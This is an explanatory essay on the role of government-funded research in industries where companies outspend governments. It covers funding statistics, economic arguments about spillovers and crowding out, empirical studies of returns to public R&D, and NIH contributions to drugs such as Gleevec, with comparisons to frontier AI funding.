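# What Public Research Does in Industries Where Companies Spend Far More, and What Carries Over to Frontier AI

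## Who pays for research, and for which part of it

Public research is research that a government pays for, whether a university, a government laboratory, or a company under contract does the work. In the United States, companies now pay for about four times as much research as the federal government does. Governments have still shaped technologies on which companies spend far more, such as medicines and computer chips. They paid for general science, built test facilities for whole industries, trained researchers, bought products before they had much of a market, and checked whether products worked.

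In frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them, companies outspend public funders by even more than in the older industries. Whether public research can play the same roles in AI depends partly on how similar the cases are, and funding is the easiest thing to compare first.

### Three kinds of work

Statisticians classify research by its purpose. *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*, the National Science Board's biennial summary for the US Congress, uses definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that seeks new knowledge with no particular use in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes or improve old ones.

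A biologist studying how a protein carries signals between cells is doing basic research. A team looking for a molecule to treat a disease by blocking that protein is doing applied research, and the company that turns the molecule into a tablet and tests it on patients is doing development. "Research and development", or R&D, covers all three, though people often call the total "research spending". In 2024, development made up 67% of US R&D spending, applied research 18% and basic research 15%.

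The boundaries between categories are imprecise because companies decide for themselves how to classify their expenses, and they sometimes change how they do it. In the survey for 2023, some companies removed expenses that did not meet the definition of research. This lowered the national total enough to make comparisons with earlier years unreliable, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from NCSES, the US government's statistical office for science.

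Basic research accounts for about a third of government research spending and 7% of private research spending, according to Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*. Newer figures are similar. The federal government paid for $58.8 billion of basic research in 2024, a little under a third of its research spending that year, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. Companies paid for 34% of the country's basic research, which works out at about $49 billion, or 7% of their own research spending.

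Federal agencies' own records show a lower share. According to the National Science Board, agencies committed 24% of their research money to basic research in fiscal 2024, 27% to applied research and 49% to development. Development's share is so large partly because the Defense Department accounts for half of all federal research commitments and spends much of that money on developing military equipment. In the life sciences, by contrast, 39% of federal research money goes to basic research and 46% to applied research.

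"Government does the science, companies make the products" fairly describes how each divides its research spending, but it is becoming less accurate about who pays for basic research. The federal share of basic research funding fell from 58% in 2000 to 40% in 2024, while the business share rose from 19% to 34%. Companies put 7% of their R&D spending into basic research, which is still a large sum because their total spending is so large.

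### From two public dollars to a quarter

Americans spent $892 billion on research in 2022. Business supplied $673 billion of it and the federal government $164 billion, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $892 Billion in 2022*. The federal government therefore spent 24 cents for each private dollar. Clancy finds that it spent more than two dollars for each private dollar in 1964, during the space race. By 1990 that figure had fallen to 75 cents. Business funding overtook federal funding during the 1980s, according to NSF's *New report shows that business R&D funding dominates the U.S. R&D enterprise*.

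The latest official estimate of total US research spending is $993 billion for 2024, with 75% from business and 19% from the federal government, or about 25 cents of federal money for every dollar from business. According to SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a later survey found that companies carried out $765 billion of research that year, close to the $769 billion estimate used in the official total.

Federal research funding nearly doubled between 1964 and 2024, from $78 billion to $148 billion in 2017 dollars. The ratio of federal to private funding reversed because private funding grew about fifteenfold over the same period.

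The recipients of federal research money also changed, which matters more for the question of what public research does. According to the yearly NCSES tables, companies received 57% of the money in 1964 and universities 8%. By 2024 companies received 19% and universities 31%. Sixty years ago, a good deal of company research was publicly funded work done in company laboratories. Most federal research money now goes to people who have no product to sell.

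Federal research funding looks likely to fall in the near future. The president requested $181.4 billion for federal R&D in fiscal 2026, 6% below the estimate for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser told Congress in July 2026 that federal research funding would decline in 2027. The $5 billion in that headline is for the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in government-backed science.

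### The industries side by side

Economy-wide ratios hide large differences between industries, and no single official series compares them. The table below combines figures from different sources, so the last column matters as much as the numbers.

For medicines, the public figure is the US health department's research budget, from NCSES. The company figures for medicines, chips, aircraft and AI are all based on the National Science Board's breakdown of business research in 2023. Its summary gives no total for chip makers, so the chip figure of about $51 billion is calculated from three others. Companies spent $39 billion on nanotechnology research, the semiconductor industry carried out 70% of it, and that work made up 54% of the industry's own research.

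Federal figures for chips and recent AI research come from the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), a White House account of federal computing research. The figure for public funding of AI in 2023 comes from NITRD, the programme that coordinates this research across agencies. The history of early computing comes from the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

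| Industry | Year | Public research | Company research | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 2023 | $52.5 billion | about $137 billion | Public: all health department research. Company: all chemical makers, mostly drug companies |
| Chips | 2023–24 | $0.9 billion at least | about $51 billion | Public: federal electronics research for computing and networks in fiscal 2024, with no Commerce Department money. Company: semiconductor makers in 2023 |
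| Aircraft | 2023–24 | no separate figure; NASA about $12 billion | no separate figure; part of about $72 billion | Public: NASA in fiscal 2024, space included and military aircraft left out. Company: all transport equipment in 2023, cars included |
| Early computing | 1945–60 | about three-quarters; $15–20 million a year by 1950 | about a quarter | All funding of the US computer field |
| Telephone networks | 1950s | small part | most, inside AT&T | Telecommunications research; no dollar figures |
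| AI | 2023 | $3.1 billion | $65 billion | Public: non-defence AI research. Company: AI research in all US industries |
| AI | 2025 | $3.3 billion ($4.2 billion with defence) | no official figure yet | Public: estimate from enacted budgets |
| AI | 2026 | $2.2 billion ($2.8 billion with defence) | no official figure yet | Public: the president's request, which later spending may exceed |

For each dollar companies spend on research, public funders spend about 38 cents in medicines and 5 cents in AI. In early computing, they spent about three dollars. The chip figure, under 2 cents, is unreliably low because it excludes all spending by the Commerce Department, which runs the main programmes of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

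The company column also slightly overstates what companies themselves spend, because it counts all the research they carried out, including research paid for by other sources. Those sources provided $86 billion of the $722 billion total in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*.

The AI rows need more care than the rest because the $3.3 billion figure for fiscal 2025 was originally a budget request. The National Science and Technology Council's later estimate is about the same, excluding the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) and DARPA, its advanced research agency.

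But very little of that money pays for anything like frontier AI. The National Institutes of Health account for about $1.26 billion of it, more than a third. They report most of that as the AI-related part of medical research programmes, under headings such as data management. The National Science Foundation, the main public funder of academic computer science, accounts for about $890 million, and the 2026 budget request would cut that to about $517 million.

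The newest official figure for company spending is three years old, and it includes a carmaker's work on driver assistance along with a laboratory's work on its next large model. Neither the company figure nor the public one separates out frontier AI research. The five-cent figure probably overstates public spending relative to company spending, because AI companies have grown so much since 2023.

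### Three kinds of money that do not add up

Newer private figures for AI mostly measure something other than research spending. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a brief from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares the $3.3 billion of federal research with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. Investment is money that investors put into companies, which may spend it on research, advertising or office rent, or leave it in the bank. Investment totals may also leave out research that an established company pays for out of its own sales.

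Capital spending is what a company pays for things that last, such as buildings and servers. The rules in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024) exclude the price of such equipment from research spending, even when only researchers use it. They instead count depreciation, the value that the equipment loses each year.

Suppose an AI company raises $10 billion, spends it all on servers for its researchers, and writes the servers off evenly over five years. Investment and capital spending statistics would each show $10 billion in the first year, while research spending would show $2 billion a year for five years. Adding the three series together would count the same $10 billion three times, for a total of $30 billion. Because AI companies buy so much hardware, news about a company's data centres is a poor guide to its research budget in that year.

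The Congressional Research Service's figures for the federal budget include the construction of research facilities and the purchase of equipment, which company research figures leave out. The early computing row in the table has a similar problem, because a large part of computing research in the 1940s and 1950s was building computers.

### When the government was the larger payer

Computing and the internet are often cited as precedents for public research on AI. Both were public successes, but they are poor examples of what a small public share of funding can achieve. According to the National Research Council, the US government dominated electronic computing before 1960 as both funder and customer. The Army paid for ENIAC, the country's first electronic digital computer. Federal contracts covered more than half of IBM's research in the 1950s and still about 35% in 1963. A government has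 more ways to steer the leading company's research when it pays for half of it than when it pays for a twentieth.

Aircraft research belongs largely in the same group, because much of it was military. Funding for computing in the 1950s was small compared with funding for aerospace and missiles. Most federal research money for business still comes from the Defense Department, which supplied 80% of it in fiscal 2024.

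The premise that public money pays for the smaller share of research fits medicines much better, and also chip research in later decades. It fits the early chip industry only in part. Defence money largely supported the new field of semiconductors, but at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, the Defense Department paid for only about 25% of transistor research during the 1950s. Telephone research in those years was mostly civilian and funded by AT&T itself. So even at the height of public funding, one very large company paid for a great deal of its own research.

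### Why companies may spend too little

The standard argument for government funding of research, even when companies have plenty of money for it, rests on spillovers, the benefits that reach people or firms who did not pay for the research. The argument comes from two economists, Richard Nelson in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Kenneth Arrow in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

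A company will turn down a $100 million research project that would earn it only $60 million, even if competitors, customers and firms in other industries would pick up ideas worth another $90 million without paying for them. The project would be worth $150 million to society, but the company would lose $40 million.

Suppose a research project costs *c*, brings the company a benefit *b* and brings others a benefit *s*, the spillover. Society gains whenever *b* + *s* is greater than *c*, but the company goes ahead only when *b* alone is greater than *c*. Projects where *b* < *c* < *b* + *s* are therefore worth doing but go undone unless someone else pays at least *c* − *b*.

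Nelson explained why basic research so often falls into that gap. Nobody can predict which products it will lead to, and many will be in industries where the company that paid for the research doesn't operate. The lag between basic science and technology is also long, and Clancy considers twenty years a reasonable figure for it.

Arrow added that knowledge is hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge what an idea is worth before seeing it and has little reason to pay afterward. Patents partly solve this problem, but they do so by restricting the use of something that would cost nothing to share. Clancy points out that a government is better placed than a private investor to fund research, because it collects taxes on the gains wherever in the country they occur.

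Large spillovers justify public money for a project only if companies would not do the work themselves. If the company in the example expected to earn $120 million instead of $60 million, the spillover would be just as large, but the company would do the work anyway. A public grant might then only replace private money, which economists call crowding out.

CSIS takes the more hopeful view that public and private AI research are complements (more of one makes the other more productive), and that public money promotes private research instead of crowding it out. In support, it says that government tends to pay for early work that companies then build on, and that federal agencies funded much of the early research on AI. Borges similarly argues in *The United States Needs Both Public and Private R&D Funding* that public basic research draws in private money. This may well be right, but the fact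 that companies build on publicly funded early work does not by itself show what they would have done without public money.

Nelson's reasoning can weaken the case for public money in some industries. A company that serves more markets can use more of its own discoveries, which helps explain why AT&T could afford Bell Laboratories. Rivals pursuing the same goal may also spend too much in total, because they repeat each other's work. A company that sells one general-purpose AI model to every industry captures much of the gain from research that makes the model more capable. It captures much less from research that mainly benefits its competitors or people who never use its products. CSIS names interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), cybersecurity and privacy as fields that companies have too little reason to fund. The spillover argument still largely holds for that kind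 of research.

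## Whether a small share of spending can still matter

Companies spend about twenty dollars on AI research for every public dollar. If public and private money funded the same kind of research, public research could account for only about a twentieth of the progress. The case for public research is that it differs from what companies fund, and economists now have some decent evidence on whether it does.

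The classic argument for public research is much older than the evidence for it. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office, sent President Truman a report called *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Bush wanted the government to pay for basic research, universities to make the discoveries, and industry to apply them. He thought companies were good at using new knowledge but too tied to commercial goals to produce enough of it. Congress created the National Science Foundation five years later, partly because of his report.

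A small public share of research spending can still matter, the argument goes, because public research differs in kind from private research. It aims at general knowledge and has no product to protect. That knowledge, and the people trained by producing it, make companies' own research more productive. Companies would not fund enough of this work themselves, because its benefits spill over to others. The ratio of the two budgets is therefore a poor guide to how much public research matters.

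The argument requires every step to be true. A small public budget has a small effect if it funds more of what companies already do. If companies would have done the general work anyway, public money changes only who pays for it.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose an industry's technical progress in a year, *Y*, depends on public research *G* and private research *P*:

*Y* = *G*ᵃ × *P*ᵇ

The exponent *a* is roughly the percentage by which progress rises when public research grows by one percent, and *b* is the same measure for private research. The two kinds of research are complements here because each multiplies the other's contribution.

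An extra public dollar adds *aY*/*G* to progress, and an extra private dollar adds *bY*/*P*. Dividing one by the other gives the value of a public dollar relative to a private one:

(*a*/*b*) × (*P*/*G*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.3, and companies spend thirty times as much as the government. An extra public dollar then adds ten times as much to progress as an extra private dollar (a third of thirty). With budgets of $1 billion and $30 billion, raising progress by 0.1% would take an extra $10 million of public money or $100 million of private money.

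If public and private spending are perfect substitutes, progress depends only on their sum, *G* + *P*, so an extra public dollar adds as much as an extra private one, however unequal the budgets are.

These numbers don't describe a real industry, and the formula has some odd implications, such as that there would be no progress at all without public research, which is hard to believe. An extra dollar of public research can also be valuable even if public research isn't the main driver of progress. In the example, doubling the public budget raises progress by 7%, while doubling the private budget raises it by 23%.

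Whether public research crowds out private research is a separate question from whether the two are substitutes, though people often confuse them. If companies cut their own research by a full dollar for every public dollar, and the two kinds of research are perfect substitutes, the public money adds nothing. But if the research a public dollar buys is worth ten times as much as the private research it replaces, nine-tenths of its value is a net gain. The effect of public spending therefore depends on what the money bought as well as on how much companies cut back.

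### How public research differs

Patents provide the most direct test of whether public research differs in kind from private research. Dyèvre (2023), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, built a dataset of nearly 10,000 listed companies and their 3.1 million patents from 1950 to 2020, and identified the federally funded patents. Publicly funded patents were more than twice as likely as private ones to draw on scientific papers, even after accounting for differences in what went into the research. They were also more likely to open new technological fields. Patents in a wider range of fields cited them, and small firms cited them disproportionately often.

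That fits the claim that public research is more general, at least for research that leads to a patent. It is harder to establish whether companies gain from public research, because a promising technology attracts both public and private money. A simple comparison would credit public research with progress that would have happened anyway.

Dyèvre dealt with this by comparing companies that were more or less exposed to budget changes caused by wars, the space race and the 1973 oil shock. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* explains exposure with the example of a solar company, which holds patents in the same technical class as the Department of Energy. A bigger energy budget should help that company more than it helps a drug maker, especially in years when the department is working on solar power. Dyèvre found that a 1% increase in a company's exposure to public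 research raised its productivity by about 0.025%. That effect is larger than it sounds, because 1% is a small budget change and US income per head has grown by only about 1.8% a year since the 1950s.

A second test compared public and private research directly. Some patent examiners are stricter than others, and applications are assigned to them more or less by chance, so luck partly determines which inventions are patented. Dyèvre used this variation to estimate that spillovers from public research raised companies' productivity two to three times as much as spillovers from private research. But an invention still exists after its patent application is rejected, so the method tests the effects of patented knowledge and only indirectly those of research.

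The results cover listed companies, which are much larger than most firms and account for 44% of US output but only 26% of jobs. In a January 2024 draft, Dyèvre reported that a 1% decline in public spillovers lowers productivity growth by 0.17%, but by June the estimate had fallen to between 0.03% and 0.08%. The drop seems to come mainly from a switch from output per worker to total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. The direction of the effect stayed the same. The claim that falling public research explains about a third of America's productivity slowdown is less well supported, because it also depends on a model of the whole economy.

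### What happened after Congress changed the budget

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) asked whether the country's productivity rises when Congress gives research more money. They collected the annual research budgets from 1947 to 2019 of the five agencies that account for about 90% of federal research spending. They found 257 changes large enough to study, meaning a rise of at least 5% or a fall of at least 2.5%.

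For each change, they read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made it. They set aside 46 changes that were reactions to the state of the economy, such as the extra health research money in the 2009 stimulus. Congress had made the rest for other reasons, such as the race with the Soviet Union or President Nixon's "war on cancer". Then they tracked productivity for fifteen years after each change.

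When a non-defence budget increase was large enough to raise the government's accumulated stock of research by 1%, business productivity ended up about 0.2% higher. Little changed for several years, and the gain showed clearly after eight to fifteen. The number of researchers rose sooner, by up to 0.5% within three to eight years. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering peaked after about ten years, more than 1% above where it would have been. Defence research produced no detectable lasting gain. Much of it is secret, and more of the money goes to development.

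Some of the 0.2% was indirect, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads and power systems after these budget increases. Excluding this indirect effect, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1% larger stock of public research raises productivity by 0.11%. This is the closest estimate in the literature to a measured value of *a*, though it is for the productivity of a whole economy, not progress in one industry.

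The government's research stock has averaged about 6.6% of GDP since the war, and dividing 0.11 by 0.066 gives a rate of return of roughly 170%. The paper's own estimates, from more than one method, range from 140% to 210%. At these rates, a dollar added to the stock eventually raises yearly output by well over a dollar.

These numbers are startlingly high, and there are reasons to be careful with them. They come from one country and about seventy years, which is not much data for an effect that takes a decade to arrive. Many of the biggest swings in spending come from NASA's budget, and without NASA the estimate stays about the same but becomes much less certain. Clancy also worries that Congress may spend more on a field just when it looks promising. Sputnik, for instance, alarmed American politicians, but it also proved that satellites could work. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to allow for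 this by including the share prices of high-tech, manufacturing and health companies, which should rise when investors see a breakthrough coming.

A high return on public research also doesn't mean that the return is higher than on private research. In a later article, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026) concluded that their figures broadly match existing estimates of the social return on private research or on all research together. If that is right, a public research dollar in the American economy has been worth closer to one private research dollar than to ten. Dyèvre's comparison suggests a higher ratio. For most of the period these economists studied, the federal share was far larger than it is today, and neither result comes from an industry where companies outspend the government twenty to one. The formula implies that a public dollar should be worth more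 in such an industry, but nobody has measured whether it is.

Many of the gains also go to other countries. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to 69 other countries and estimates that the worldwide return on American non-defence research is about twice the domestic return. On this estimate, the US government cannot tax about half of the benefits.

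### Who benefits from a grant

National averages cannot show who benefits from a particular piece of research. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Winning firms are probably better than losing ones, so comparing the two would be misleading. But some states automatically add money to the federal grants their firms win. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that firms do not compete for this extra money, so it works rather like a random bonus.

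Myers and Lanahan matched the text of the grants to the patent office's technical classes so they could count additional patents in the relevant fields, including those of inventors who never cited the funded firm. For every patent that grant recipients produced, other people produced three more. About 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from the ones the grants were for.

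This is strong evidence of spillovers, because the bonus money allows a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without it. It is weaker evidence for Bush's view, because the grants went to small firms working on energy technology rather than to universities doing general science. Public research evidently doesn't have to be basic to benefit others. The study also doesn't compare the funded work with similar work that companies paid for themselves, which might have spilled over just as much.

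### Papers, patents and people

The studies discussed so far treat public research as one thing. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful challenge to the argument by separating what universities produce into scientific papers, patented inventions and people with doctorates. It examines how 3,372 listed American companies responded to each between 1986 and 2015.

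They first had to decide which papers, patents and people were relevant to which company. For papers, they looked at the scientific fields in which the company's staff had published. For patents, they used the technical classes in which the company held patents. For people, they used a language model to compare summaries of 771,023 doctoral dissertations with summaries of company patents. One engineer, for example, finished a dissertation at MIT in 2000 on the wiring inside computer chips. The method linked it to the chip maker Lattice, which hired him the next year.

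In simple comparisons, companies patented more where there were more relevant papers, university patents or doctorates. But a promising technology could produce that pattern by attracting universities and companies at the same time, even if the university research didn't help the companies. Arora and colleagues therefore needed changes in public funding that had nothing to do with technology, and they found them in congressional politics. Agencies' research budgets tend to be larger when the subcommittee that sets them has more Democrats, and also when its majority is narrow. They predicted budgets from the make-up of these subcommittees, then used the predictions to estimate how much relevant university research each company would face.

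This correction changed the sign of the result for university patents. The table shows what happened to companies when each kind of university output rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation.

| University output | Company patents | Company papers | Prominent scientists employed | Company research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | −51% | −33% | −8% | −38% (weak evidence) |
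| Doctorates | +53% | +22% | +9% | +33% |
| Papers | little or none | little or none | little or none | little or none |

The percentages are large partly because they describe large changes. An increase of one standard deviation would nearly triple the average stock of relevant university patents, or multiply the number of relevant doctorates by two and a half. Arora and colleagues also calculated the percentages by extending the slope at the average in a straight line, although the curve in their equation flattens out. Following the curve gives a fall of about 25% in company patents for the increase in university patents, and a rise of about 38% for the increase in doctorates. For small changes, 1% more university patents means about a quarter of a percent fewer company patents, and 1% more doctorates means about a third of a percent more.

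Arora and colleagues think university inventions reduce company research probably because startups take the inventions to market, leaving established companies with less to gain from inventing. If companies were instead licensing the inventions to avoid doing the research themselves, they should become more valuable, since they would be getting useful technology cheaply, but the researchers found that their market value fell.

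This is crowding out, but it need not be a loss to society. The sample includes only listed companies, so an invention that moves from a big company to a university startup counts as a decline even if the public gets the same product sooner. Arora and colleagues estimate that the growth of university patents and doctorates together lowered company patents by 1.5% a year over the period. They call the net effect relatively small, though by their own figures it reaches more than 40% of the average company's yearly patents by the end.

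The finding about papers is the hardest to reconcile with Bush's model, which says that industry needs published science that anyone can use. The finding is open to some doubt, because the measure sorts papers into only 25 broad fields, such as chemistry or mathematics, and can easily miss the few papers that matter to a particular company. The measure also captures slow effects poorly, because a paper loses 15% of its weight each year. After twenty years, roughly the lag between basic science and technology, it counts for about 4% as much as a new one.

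Funding for papers is also hard to separate from funding for training. Doctoral students learn by doing research, often on a public grant that pays for both. If a government stopped funding papers because companies don't respond to them, it would soon have fewer graduates, whom companies do respond to.

The 2023 working paper reported "little or no response" to abstract knowledge and questioned whether public science feeds company research through spillovers at all. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, a retitled revision, softens that claim. *Management Science* has accepted it, as Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026) reported in April. The new abstract describes "little direct contemporaneous response on average" to university papers, which leaves room for indirect or slow effects. The main results for patents and doctorates remain.

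The effects also differed between companies. Arora and colleagues counted a company as at the technological frontier in any year when it was in the top tenth for patents that combined technologies in new ways. For these companies, the drop in patents almost disappeared, and the benefit from additional doctorates was about 50% larger than for other companies. The life sciences were another exception. When university patents increased, company patents there still fell, but company papers did not. Other economists have found that grants from the National Institutes of Health lead to more company patents, and Arora and colleagues warn against assuming that other industries work the same way.

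### Crowding out and scientists' pay

The oldest worry about public research funding is that it replaces private funding. Another is that it raises the cost of hiring scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, starts from the fact that most research spending goes to pay. Training a physicist takes years, so a sudden increase in government funding for physics mostly raises the pay of existing physicists.

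Using survey data on wages, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Economists who ignore this may overestimate the effect of research policy by 30% to 50%. At 50%, a programme that appears to produce fifteen inventions really produces ten. Companies that receive no public money also have to pay the higher salaries, so they can afford less research.

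This is a problem for much of the evidence on the other side, which measures research in dollars. If public funding pushes up pay, company research budgets can rise without any more research being done. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) describes a study of rich countries that fits this pattern, in which subsidies raised research spending more than research employment.

Researchers have long studied how often public money displaces private money, without reaching a firm conclusion. Fornaro summarises several earlier reviews. In one from 2014, about 60% of the studies found crowding in, and the rest found crowding out or no clear effect. In another, older studies tended to find crowding out, while newer ones, with better methods, tended not to. A third pooled 52 studies and corrected for the tendency to publish only striking results. It rejected crowding out but found only a small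 amount of additional private research.

In Fornaro's reading of the past twenty years, public support reliably increases company research but has less certain effects on innovation and productivity. In Finland, one study of research grants found no significant effect on productivity in the first five years, while another found gains in the long run. Two more found that subsidies helped less efficient firms stay in business. In the American space race, counties with the relevant industries grew, but each dollar of spending added only about 40 cents to output, which is low for government spending.

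Most of this literature is about subsidies and tax breaks for companies, so it is limited evidence about Bush's model. A company can spend a grant on a project it would have done anyway. A university laboratory has no product plan, so there is less private work for a grant to replace. Arora and colleagues' result on university patents suggests that grants to universities can still replace private work, particularly when universities start to do what companies do.

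Fieldhouse and Mertens offer the best reply to the claim that public money simply displaces private money. After an increase in non-defence research, private research rose by as much as 20 cents for each federal dollar. For defence research, the rise was 85 cents after about five years, but the effect later became a decline of about the same size. De Souza and colleagues found no displacement abroad. Private research in other rich countries rose slightly after American budget increases, and they found no sign that the United States was drawing researchers away from those countries, though the data on researchers are limited.

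Goolsbee's objection is weaker over longer periods, because the supply of scientists is nearly fixed in a given year but can grow over a decade. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in public research funding were followed by more researchers and, later, more doctorates. The effect also depends on whether a grant pays to hire existing scientists, which adds to the demand for them, or to train new ones, which adds to the supply. Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001) examines this choice. Arora and colleagues' finding that doctorates increase company research favours subsidizing supply.

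The sceptics' strongest claim, that public research just replaces private research, looks wrong as a general rule. But an extra 20 cents of private spending per public dollar is modest, and some of it may be higher pay rather than more research. The case for public research therefore has to depend mainly on what the public dollar itself buys.

### Bush's division of labour today

Bush's assumption that companies would leave general science to others has held up worse than the rest of his model. Donald Stokes, a political scientist, argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that the model was never a good description of how science works. Louis Pasteur helped found microbiology while trying to solve practical problems for brewers and winemakers. He sought both understanding and practical use, and work like his does not fit easily into Bush's sequence, in which universities make discoveries and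 industry then applies them.

The institutions have changed as well. American universities received about twenty-five times as many patents in 2016 as in 1981, though from a small base, and basic research fell from 67% of their research spending in 1980 to 62% in 2021. Startups now often turn discoveries into products. Many large companies have cut back on scientific research, and corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs and Xerox PARC have declined. Arora and colleagues suspect that this cutback is one reason companies respond so little to published papers, because a company needs scientists of its own to use other people's research.

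In AI, by contrast, companies became more involved in published research. They contributed to 10% of the papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, in 2004 and to 30% in 2016. By then some of the best-known researchers in the field worked for companies. This weakens the assumption that companies won't do general research themselves, at least when they expect to profit from it.

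Public research can matter without a one-way path from university to factory, which Stokes's objection and the corporate AI papers both count against. To matter, it has to provide something companies need and would not otherwise get enough of. Based on Arora and colleagues' evidence, the clearest candidate is trained people, and the companies at the frontier, which do the most research themselves, gain the most from them.

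## Basic research behind new medicines

Researchers can follow public money more closely in medicines than in any other industry. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, records its grants and the papers they supported, and drug patents cite many of those papers. Companies list the patents on most of their drugs with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale. In *Taking Stock*, Sampat calls medical research policy perhaps the best setting for studying science funding. It may not be typical, since Arora and colleagues found that the life sciences were an exception to some of their results.

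### From target to tablet

A drug project usually starts with a target. This is a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that plays a part in a disease and that a drug could block or stimulate. Finding one takes years of research on how cells behave, and many of the people doing it have no drug in mind. Chemists or biologists then look for a molecule that acts on the target without doing too much harm elsewhere. They test and modify many candidates, first in the laboratory and then in animals.

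Trials in people come next. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* (Zhou, Jackson and Ledley, 2023) gives average company costs for 60 drugs: $55 million for phase 1, $104 million for phase 2 and $298 million for phase 3.

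Most drug candidates fail before approval. For every drug approved, sponsors run about 8.5 phase 1 trials, 5 phase 2 trials and 1.8 phase 3 trials, according to figures used in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues, 2023). A company whose drug gets through all three phases can apply to the FDA for approval.

Public money goes mostly to the start of this sequence and company money to the end. Companies launched more than 99% of the drugs that the FDA approved in the 2010s, but they also do basic research. *The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding* (Schulthess, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier estimate that the public sector achieved 54% of the basic science milestones behind important drugs and companies achieved 27%.

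Governments sometimes go beyond basic research. Traficonte's *Government Research* describes how NIH scientists worked out in January 2020 which part of the new coronavirus a vaccine should imitate. They then worked with a drug company to combine that part with mRNA technology, producing the Moderna vaccine.

### Who paid for Gleevec

Gleevec, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, followed the usual sequence, but the first step took decades. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford, working in Philadelphia, noticed an unusually short chromosome in the blood cells of patients with this cancer. In 1973 Janet Rowley, at the University of Chicago, found that two chromosomes had swapped pieces. Researchers in the United States and the Netherlands showed in the 1980s that the swap joins two genes, BCR and ABL. The joined gene produces a protein that makes white blood cells multiply out of control,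 and that protein became the drug's target.

Public funders paid for much of this research. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as decades of government-funded work on gene mutation and cell signalling.

Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss firm that became part of Novartis in 1996, paid for the molecule that became Gleevec, and its chemists made it in the company's own laboratories. Brian Druker, a cancer doctor in Oregon whose laboratory had public and charitable grants, found that it killed leukaemia cells. Novartis then sponsored the clinical trials and paid most of their cost, and the FDA approved Gleevec in 2001, 41 years after the discovery in Philadelphia. Patients who respond to it now survive at rates similar to those of the general population, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing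 medicines*.

In Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, Druker says that his work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded research. His list includes the discovery of BCR-ABL, gene cloning, chromosome banding (a way of staining chromosomes to tell them apart) and the discovery of kinases, the protein family that BCR-ABL belongs to. Much of that work had nothing to do with leukaemia.

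The company's chemists could say the same about their own part, because knowing the target doesn't cure anyone. When both contributions are necessary, each side can claim the whole drug, and there is no correct way to divide the credit. A more useful question is how many drugs would be missing or late without the public money. A link from a drug back to a grant doesn't show this, because someone else might have done the same research. Most of the evidence on medicines still consists of such links, because they are much easier to collect.

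### Working back from approved drugs

The best-known tracing study is by Galkina Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues (2018), in *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016*. They searched PubMed, a public index of medical papers, for the names of all 210 new drugs that the FDA approved in those years and the names of the drugs' targets. They found about 131,000 papers on the drugs and nearly 2 million on the 151 known targets. They used NIH records to match papers to grants, and counted one year of a grant's cost for each year in which it produced a relevant paper.

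All 210 drugs had some NIH-funded research behind them. The grants cost $115 billion between 2000 and 2016, about a fifth of the NIH's budget over that period. Research on the drugs' targets, in papers that did not mention the drugs themselves, made up 94% of the grant-years and 89% of the money.

The finding about "every drug" is less impressive than it sounds, because the average target had about 13,000 papers and the NIH had helped pay for 30% of them. A target with no NIH-funded papers would have been a surprise. The method also counts papers that nobody working on the drug read, and it leaves out things that probably mattered, such as general laboratory techniques and research funded by other public agencies.

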